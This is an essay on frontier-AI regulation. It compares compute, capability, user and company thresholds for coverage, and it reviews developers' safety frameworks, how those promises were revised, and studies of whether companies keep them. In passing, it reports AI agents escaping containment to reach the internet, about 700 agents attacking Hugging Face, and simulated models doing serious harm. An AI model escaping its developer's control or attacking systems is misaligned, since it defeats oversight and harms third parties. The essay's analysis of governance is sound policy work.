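Khan's emphasis on executives avoids part of the problem with damages, because executives can be sent to prison and can't pass a sentence on to an insurer. Damages deter an executive no better than they deter the company, since even a billionaire has far less money than a trillion-dollar company, and companies often insure their executives or pay their legal costs. But to get a prison sentence, prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind, which is difficult if the executive didn't know what the agents were doing.

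American food and drug law is an exception because it can hold executives criminally liable for violations they had the authority to prevent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. That conviction depended on a statute about food, so Congress would probably have to write a similar one for AI.

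## If a law targets development, what should bring a developer under it?

A law on AI development has to state which developers it covers. If it applied to everyone who trains an AI model, a student training a handwriting-recognition model on a laptop would have to file the same paperwork as OpenAI. The main criteria legislators could use are training compute, the model's measured capabilities, its number of users, and the size of its developer.

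### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. American lawmakers have usually set the threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several state laws still use the figure.

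*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020 that performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 53,000 of these chips for a week to reach 10^25 operations, and 530,000 to reach 10^26. But the compute used in training has grown about fourfold a year, and at that pace the largest models take only about 20 months to get from one threshold to the other.

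Heim and Koessler defend compute as an "initial filter". A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning any trade secrets. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, so a developer that cuts its compute to escape the law will usually end up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so most small companies stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler, who don't claim that compute measures danger, would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use tests to decide which safeguards those models need.

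### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think thresholds based on training compute began to fail with this release. (They place it just after the veto of California's SB 1047, but it came about two weeks before.) A reasoning model does better at many tasks when it has longer to think, and training compute doesn't include that thinking time. If a bank gives the model ten seconds and a hacker gives it ten hours, the hacker has a more capable system with the same training compute.

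Small models also caught up with larger ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, released alongside o1, beat many much larger models at mathematics and coding, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

The training that follows pretraining also matters more than it used to. It once took about 1 percent of a model's training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates of 10 to 20 percent by 2025. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count because it was small and because other companies often repeat it on a finished model. But they also cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 10^26.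 The newer American laws do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), which is an improvement, but counting the operations doesn't capture their disproportionate effect on performance.

A compute threshold also applies to each model separately, while developers increasingly run many together. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, but the models behind them would have had the same training compute if only one agent had taken part.

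It is also hard to decide which computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include a training run that crashed and restarted, or the computing it used to generate artificial training data. The preamble to the EU's Act counts artificial data, while the American definitions don't mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that states would answer such questions differently, so that a model could fall under the law in one state and not in the next. So far the states have avoided this, at least in the text of their laws. The thresholds in Illinois's law are "materially identical" to those in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

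These problems weaken Heim and Koessler's argument but don't refute it. A filter can catch some harmless models without doing much damage, because later tests will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because nobody will then test it. Reasoning models and better post-training make such misses more likely, which is a reason to lower the threshold or add another trigger.

### How many models will cross the lines?

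The drawback of a low threshold is that regulators may have to deal with a great many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to estimate how many. They projected that the world's computing for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for public release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

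| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The latest count is vague. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, written after Illinois passed its law in 2026, puts "only a handful" of models above 10^26 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If a handful means five, the number would have to more than double every year to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. That is plausible given that computing grows fourfold a year, but the forecast is untested. Outsiders also have to estimate the compute of many models, because developers don't publish it.

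The forecast counts models, but most duties fall on companies. If one developer releases ten models above the threshold, a regulator has to read about all ten but supervise only one company. The count also includes models that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate, such as those available only in China.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that would cover any model whose training run was at least a tenth the size of the largest so far. With that threshold, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a model that was as dangerous as before could drop out of the law because a rival had trained a bigger one.

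Somebody therefore has to keep adjusting a fixed threshold, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers build the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But if models just above the threshold turn out to be harmless, regulators should raise it. EU officials can do either. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the regulator could only raise it. That protects small developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its authority, but if dangerous models become cheap to train, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

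### Capabilities and users

A law might be simpler if it covered the models that can do dangerous things. A model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon is worrying no matter how much compute went into it, and Heim and Koessler agree that measured capability tracks risk better than compute does.

A law triggered by dangerous capabilities can apply only after somebody has tested the model for them. By then the developer has trained it, and some of the danger may already have arisen. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering dangerous capabilities brings a company under the law, the company has a good reason not to look for them. Today the public depends largely on developers to look for them.

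A law can avoid this by using compute to decide who must test and capability to decide what happens next. A developer then can't avoid the law by not testing, because the duty to test doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic (2026) allowed for something similar in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The framework starts with a threshold based on training compute and adds that one based on capabilities may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

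The number of users measures how many people and organizations depend on a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. If an attacker finds a way to manipulate it, many systems could fail at once, even if the model has no special weapons capabilities. The EU's AI Act partly accounts for this by letting the European Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

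But a model has no users while its developer is training it, so a trigger based on users would have missed the OpenAI prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Such a trigger would also cover a lot of harmless software, such as a popular spelling checker. It is most useful alongside a compute trigger, to catch small models that many people depend on.

### California's first attempt

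In 2024, California legislators added the $100 million cost condition to SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, after critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so the compute threshold of 10^26 operations alone would eventually cover ordinary models. Legislators also covered developers that modified somebody else's large model, if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

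The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message gave two main objections to the trigger. He thought focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and would have applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions.

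If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the bill covered too little, and if a large model is harmless when it does simple work, the bill also covered too much. A rough proxy can have both faults, but they need different fixes. o1-mini's capabilities have since strengthened the first objection. The second objection is the argument for regulating uses, and it doesn't help with a model that escapes during a test.

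Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to study the matter. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended choosing a trigger to suit the purpose of each rule. They considered compute the most attractive measure of a model's cost, but thought legislators should usually combine it with other measures. They liked the idea of triggers based on risk assessments or real-world effects, but saw practical difficulties with both. They were sceptical of generic triggers based on the developer, such as its number of employees, since a small team can build a powerful model.

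That September, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It asks much less of developers than SB 1047 did, but it still uses the 10^26 line. It replaces the condition about training costs with a second tier for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which owe most of the duties. Newsom had worried about small models, and SB 53 doesn't cover them, but he apparently found the compute line acceptable once the duties attached to it were light.

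### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company itself. Their example threshold is $1 billion in yearly research spending, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They say Congress could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug manufacturers. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, and once a pill has shipped, nothing its manufacturer does will normally make it more dangerous. A bank's safety depends on how the whole institution behaves, and a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. A developer is like a bank because it keeps changing its models after release, and its security and staff affect all of them.

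A company trigger also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to new tools, and requiring a new safety report after every small change would be absurd. The FRONTIER Act requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but gives the regulator 180 days to define "substantially modified". Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running, and separately on any major decision in between.

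A developer might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and the FRONTIER Act and the state laws count a developer's affiliates together with the developer. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden reorganisation that left one just below the threshold would be hard to hide.

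It matters more whether the law measures revenue or spending. An earlier federal draft relied on revenue alone, which, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, would have let a rich laboratory with nothing to sell train frontier models and owe nothing. The post calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and its lowest closes the loophole by covering anyone who has started training a model above 10^26, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms. The higher tiers apply to developers that, over the previous 36 months, had:

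- more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending (large);
- more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending (very large, currently about five companies).

Because both conditions must hold, part of the loophole remains. A laboratory with $8 billion of investors' money and no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. It would have to report serious incidents and publish information about any frontier model it released, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an annual audit. Anthropic's framework avoids this by covering a developer of models above 10^25 that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

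Neither federal proposal is law. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. By December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, which a trigger based on users would not detect.

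Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's bill in October. The company told Reuters that the draft represents the proposals in its framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. After criticism from safety advocates, it promised to rewrite the part about overriding state laws, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains the bill's coverage using the framework's thresholds, so the comparison below uses those.

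### Three developers under six triggers

Suppose three developers each do enough business in the right places for the law to reach them. The first is a large laboratory that earns $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion a year on AI. It used more than 10^26 operations to train its best model, and it also trains a small reasoning model from scratch with 5 × 10^24. The second is a start-up that earns $20 million a year and spends $200 million. It trains an efficient model with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. The third is a trading firm that earns $3 billion a year and spends $600 million of it on AI. It trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own trades.

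| Trigger | Laboratory's small reasoning model | Start-up's open model | Trading firm's private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Below the line, unless the Commission designates it | Covered | Probably not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Company covered, model not | Not covered | Covered, upper tier |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Company covered, model not | Not covered | Covered, upper tier |
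| FRONTIER Act | Company covered in the top tier, model not | Not covered | Covered, middle tier |
| Anthropic's framework | Company covered, with the model in its risk reports | Not covered | Unclear |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Company covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A law can cover a company and still miss one of its models, as with the small reasoning model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require a large developer to have a safety framework, but the framework has to apply only to its frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the laboratory made the small model by trimming down its largest one, the small model might be covered, because the original training run would arguably count toward the threshold. Two models with the same abilities could therefore be treated differently because of how the laboratory made them. Anthropic's version handles this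 better, since a developer's risk reports would have to cover every model it offers to outsiders.

Only the EU's Act covers the start-up. Publishing the weights wouldn't exempt it, although it could try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. If the start-up had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would have fallen into the lowest tier of the California and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework would still impose no obligations on it, because it earns and spends too little.

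The rules differ most in how they treat the trading firm. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply once a developer puts a model on the market, which this firm never does. The state laws count all of a company's revenue, so trading profits put the firm in the same tier as a leading AI laboratory. Anthropic's framework counts only "AI-derived" revenue, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that includes profits from trades that a model chose. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample leaves out the firm because the firm spends less than $1 billion a year, even though they give AI used privately on the financial markets as an example of a danger. A lower spending threshold would include the firm.

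No trigger covers all three models. Combining the EU's lower compute threshold with duties that apply to everything a covered company builds, whether or not it sells anything, would give the broadest coverage. But this would also cover the start-up, which may be harmless. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin defends the act's spending tiers, saying they let smaller companies spend their time building technology and not "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". A light first duty, such as notifying the regulator and running a standard set of tests, would limit the burden on these companies.

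### The cheap and dangerous model

The start-up also illustrates the most serious objection to entity-based regulation. If its $200 million a year produced a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, Ball and Ramakrishnan's law wouldn't apply, and neither would most of the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but they reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive dangers, so a law for them would still be necessary even if it weren't enough.

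Legislators could narrow the gap by setting lower thresholds for particularly sensitive subjects. Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Legislators could also cover any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a rule might be reasonable if legislators wrote it cautiously. The rule would give small developers a reason not to test their models, so outsiders would need to be able to test them too, which is at least possible when the weights are public.

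None of these triggers would work for long if many small companies could build dangerous models. Compute and spending triggers both assume that such models are expensive. If that stops being true, regulators will no longer have a short list of developers to inspect, which is one of the main practical advantages of regulating development. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such controls would work without close cooperation between governments, and would rather see society invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

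## Why should developers stop themselves, and what have they promised?

A lawsuit can punish a developer only after something has gone wrong, so somebody has to stop dangerous work before that. Huang thinks it should be the developer. He says in Business Today that if "you're not confident in its functionality, capability, or safety, then don't release it", and adds that market forces already give companies enough reason to hold back. He told Ezra Klein that if developers can't contain their experiments at all, the answer is to "shut the labs down". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also trusts the market. Business Today quotes him as saying that any developer that neglects alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) "will fall behind".

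### The case for the developer

The developer usually sees the evidence first. One of OpenAI's teams noticed agents reaching the internet in late May 2026, when nobody outside the company could have known about it.

A developer can also act within hours. Its staff know which jobs are running on which machines, and they can stop one without shutting down the rest or asking permission. A government official would first have to hear about the problem, understand it, and issue an order that could survive a challenge in court. The developer may also have to pay for the damage, which gives it some reason to be careful, though too little if the damage would exceed what the company is worth.

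These are good reasons for the developer to be the first to stop, but not for it to be the only one able to stop the work. A factory worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine should press the stop button rather than call the safety inspectorate, but the inspectorate can still close the factory if nobody presses the button. The people who see the evidence first also have the most to lose from stopping, and they can misread that evidence, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let a suspicious test continue.

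### How would a company know that it had lost control?

Huang's advice depends on a company recognising that its work is out of control. People could reasonably disagree about what that means, so a company that wants to carry on can choose a definition under which it still has control. If control means that agents stay where the developer put them, OpenAI lost it in May. If it means knowing what the agents are doing, OpenAI had lost it by the time they attacked Hugging Face. But if it means being able to switch them off, OpenAI may never have lost it.

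Control is also a matter of degree. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its own break-ins, the newer models did serious harm less often than Claude Mythos 5, but still did so roughly 30 percent of the time. Anthropic can't tell from Huang's advice whether that is good enough to continue.

Whether a company pauses its work will depend partly on what the person deciding already believes. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang told CBS News there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030, and that the industry should go as fast as it can. Weeks earlier, he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina treats this as a reversal, though the two remarks are compatible if no company feels out of control. But an executive who is certain that the worst won't happen will probably need a lot of evidence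 before feeling out of control.

At the leading companies, executives decide whether development can go ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

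Outsiders may soon see more of the evidence. In September 2026, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, approved of the direction but said the details still needed work. Such an evaluator could learn of a problem as early as the staff did, but the access wouldn't include the power to stop anything.

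### How a safety framework works

Leading developers have tried to settle some of these questions in advance by publishing safety frameworks. In a framework, a developer promises that if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, particular safeguards will be in place before the developer goes further. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

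The process has four steps, and Anthropic's rule about chemical and biological weapons has gone through most of them.

1. The developer sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. It tests whether a model has crossed the threshold.
3. If the model has, the developer must apply specified safeguards. Anthropic calls the set for this threshold ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. It includes programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material, and better protection against theft of the weights.
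4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must stop until they are.

Testing its models proved harder than Anthropic expected. The models came to know enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model can help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

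In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to the relevant models anyway, as a precaution. The company says the policy led it to develop better methods of blocking dangerous material than it otherwise would have. That is its own account, and it had other reasons to keep its products from helping terrorists, but a public promise with a threshold attached plausibly helped people focus on the problem.

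Anthropic never reached the fourth step in this case, because the safeguards were feasible at what it calls a reasonable cost. Deciding whether to give a model the benefit of the doubt is different when the safeguards don't exist yet and caution means stopping work for months.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic's original promise was the clearest. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 version, in which Anthropic said its system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

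Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as telling TIME that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

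Anthropic had other reasons too. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade governments or other companies that a threshold had been crossed, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards the old policy would eventually have required. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

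The new policy requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which the company says are "not hard commitments". Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk for themselves. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team. For now, the test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

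Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, which it describes in an appendix. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, though it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

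Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, and a careless competitor is three months behind. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic isn't far enough ahead for the first and the competitor isn't safe enough for the second. If Anthropic justified carrying on mainly by pointing to the competitor, it would need approval from the board and the trust. That is a real check, but it leaves the decision within Anthropic's own governance. Both promises also depend on knowing what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information.

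The revision drew a lot of criticism. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic changed its promise rather than breaking it. It had always described the policy as a living document, it announced the change openly, and it says it acted before reaching the higher safety levels. But accepting that defence means accepting much of what the critics say. According to Semafor, a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes were useful because he couldn't untie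 them when he heard the singing. Anthropic was able to change its promise, and did so when it began to expect that stopping would be costly.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The version of 8 July 2026 still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### When would the others stop?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* appeared in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. It set one risk threshold for releasing a model and a higher one for developing it further, a distinction thezvi praised in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. It could continue developing a model only if that risk was "high" or lower, so work on a model rated "critical" had to wait.

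The 2025 version instead requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a High threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches a Critical threshold, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI also undertakes to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets the company end the halt by writing down those safeguards and controls, although it must still put the safeguards in place before it can properly continue. A critic complained in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that even for the High threshold it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" to show that safeguards against misuse worked.

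According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the change doesn't increase the overall risk. So Anthropic wasn't the first to make its promises depend partly on competitors.

OpenAI's halt clause was nearly tested in August 2026. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced that, on preliminary evidence, it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it was then developing. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*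 (2026), it said Astra "may meet" the threshold.

It is unclear whether the promise to halt applied, because the clause covers a model that has the capability, and OpenAI had said only that Astra might. OpenAI paused some of its work, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but not all development. It also announced that it was rewriting the framework, which The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes as the document OpenAI used to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. There may have been good reasons for a rewrite, since the old rules hadn't prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the company was changing its limits while judging whether it had crossed one.

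Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, was looser than Anthropic's. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests. Later revisions also changed what counted as reaching a threshold. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that one of Google DeepMind's thresholds had applied to AI that substantially accelerated research, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The newer wording mentions only "historical rates", though the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Without the 2x example, outsiders have no figure to argue about, which makes it much harder to hold the company to "substantially".

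In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the "critical" risk threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated." That condition leaves a lot to Meta's judgment, because a company that expects to find a solution eventually can keep working while it looks. Meta rewrote the framework in 2026, and Zhu counted 57 commitments that Meta had added, 13 it had strengthened, and 11 it had weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

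### Senator Sanders and the three promises

On 10 August 2026, Bernie Sanders published a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that quoted these promises back to them. He told them to keep their word and pause AI development. Townhall (2026), a conservative site that opposes a pause, printed the letter. Sanders wrote that "AI capabilities have reached a critical threshold," and his evidence included the companies' loss of control over their systems and news that people had used AI to create new viruses.

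Sanders's quotation from Anthropic is nearly accurate but out of date. In 2023 the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures tied to the model's safety level, a detail Sanders left out. But Anthropic withdrew the promise almost six months before he wrote. Firstpost reported that the company would no longer abide by it, and that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Sanders could fairly have accused Anthropic of abandoning its promise, but not of breaking one still in force.

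The only words quoted from OpenAI, "halt further development", were in its current framework. Sanders says the halt would last until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI's wording refers to specifying safeguards, but his summary is reasonable because the company separately requires safeguards during development. He was also right to press OpenAI in particular, because it had just said it couldn't rule out a Critical model.

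Sanders presents Meta's promise accurately, including the condition that the risk can't be mitigated. However, his letter contains no evidence that a Meta model had reached Meta's threshold. Each company had promised to stop work on its own models when they crossed a threshold it had set. Sanders treated these thresholds as one that "AI capabilities" had crossed, then asked for a halt to all AI development, which none of the three companies had promised. His case is stronger when he adds that the Senate will act if the companies don't.

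### Do companies keep their promises?

The most thorough study looked at an older set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing their models for dangers and protecting unreleased weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether the companies had kept them. (The Huang here is Kayla Huang, not Jensen.)

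They broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company using only what that company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company scored a point on a question if it had published enough evidence that it had kept that part of the promise.

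| Score (percent) | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83.3 | OpenAI |
| 80.0 | Anthropic |
| 76.7 | Google |
| 73.3 | Microsoft |
| 66.7 | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3 | IBM |
| 50.0 | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.4 | Cohere |
| 36.7 | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3 | Apple |

The companies' average score was 53 percent. (The table leaves out Adobe because the paper lists its score as 36.7 percent, but the paper's averages suggest it should be 50.) The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies scored at most two points out of three.

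A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies generally hadn't promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some, such as Palantir, mostly don't develop large models. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, including many that didn't produce any.

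The high scores of OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore evidence that they took public promises more seriously than most companies did, or at least documented them better. But none of the eight commitments was a promise to stop, so a company could score 100 percent without showing that it would give up even a week of training.

The promises also formally outlasted the administration that had asked for them. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, journalists asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. Only a handful would comment publicly, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

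Zhu's 2026 study is the closest to a successor, though it measures whether developers change their promises, not whether they keep them. He collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions by seven companies. When developers made a meaningful change to an existing commitment, 75 percent of the time they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. He counted 86 meaningful changes in Anthropic's February 2026 revision, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added a new one. In OpenAI's 2025 revision, the corresponding figures were 30, 2 and 10.

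The 75 percent excludes new commitments. If they are included, just under half of all changes weakened a commitment. That is less alarming, but a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Developers who published explanations of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weaker commitments and 52 percent of the stronger ones. Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding things, since the people who write these explanations may simply be proud of what they have added.

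Claude models did much of the first sorting of these changes, and no second person independently checked Zhu's decisions. When models repeated the work, their results mostly matched his on whether a commitment had become weaker, but matched less often on whether the company had disclosed the change. The general direction is probably reliable, but the exact percentages may not be.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that such drift is unsurprising because developers write the commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the text whenever they like. It also acknowledges that several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests, so the frameworks do sometimes influence decisions. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is harsher. It says that over the past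 two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them, and that no outside standard prevented this.

### The White House accord

The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

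- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

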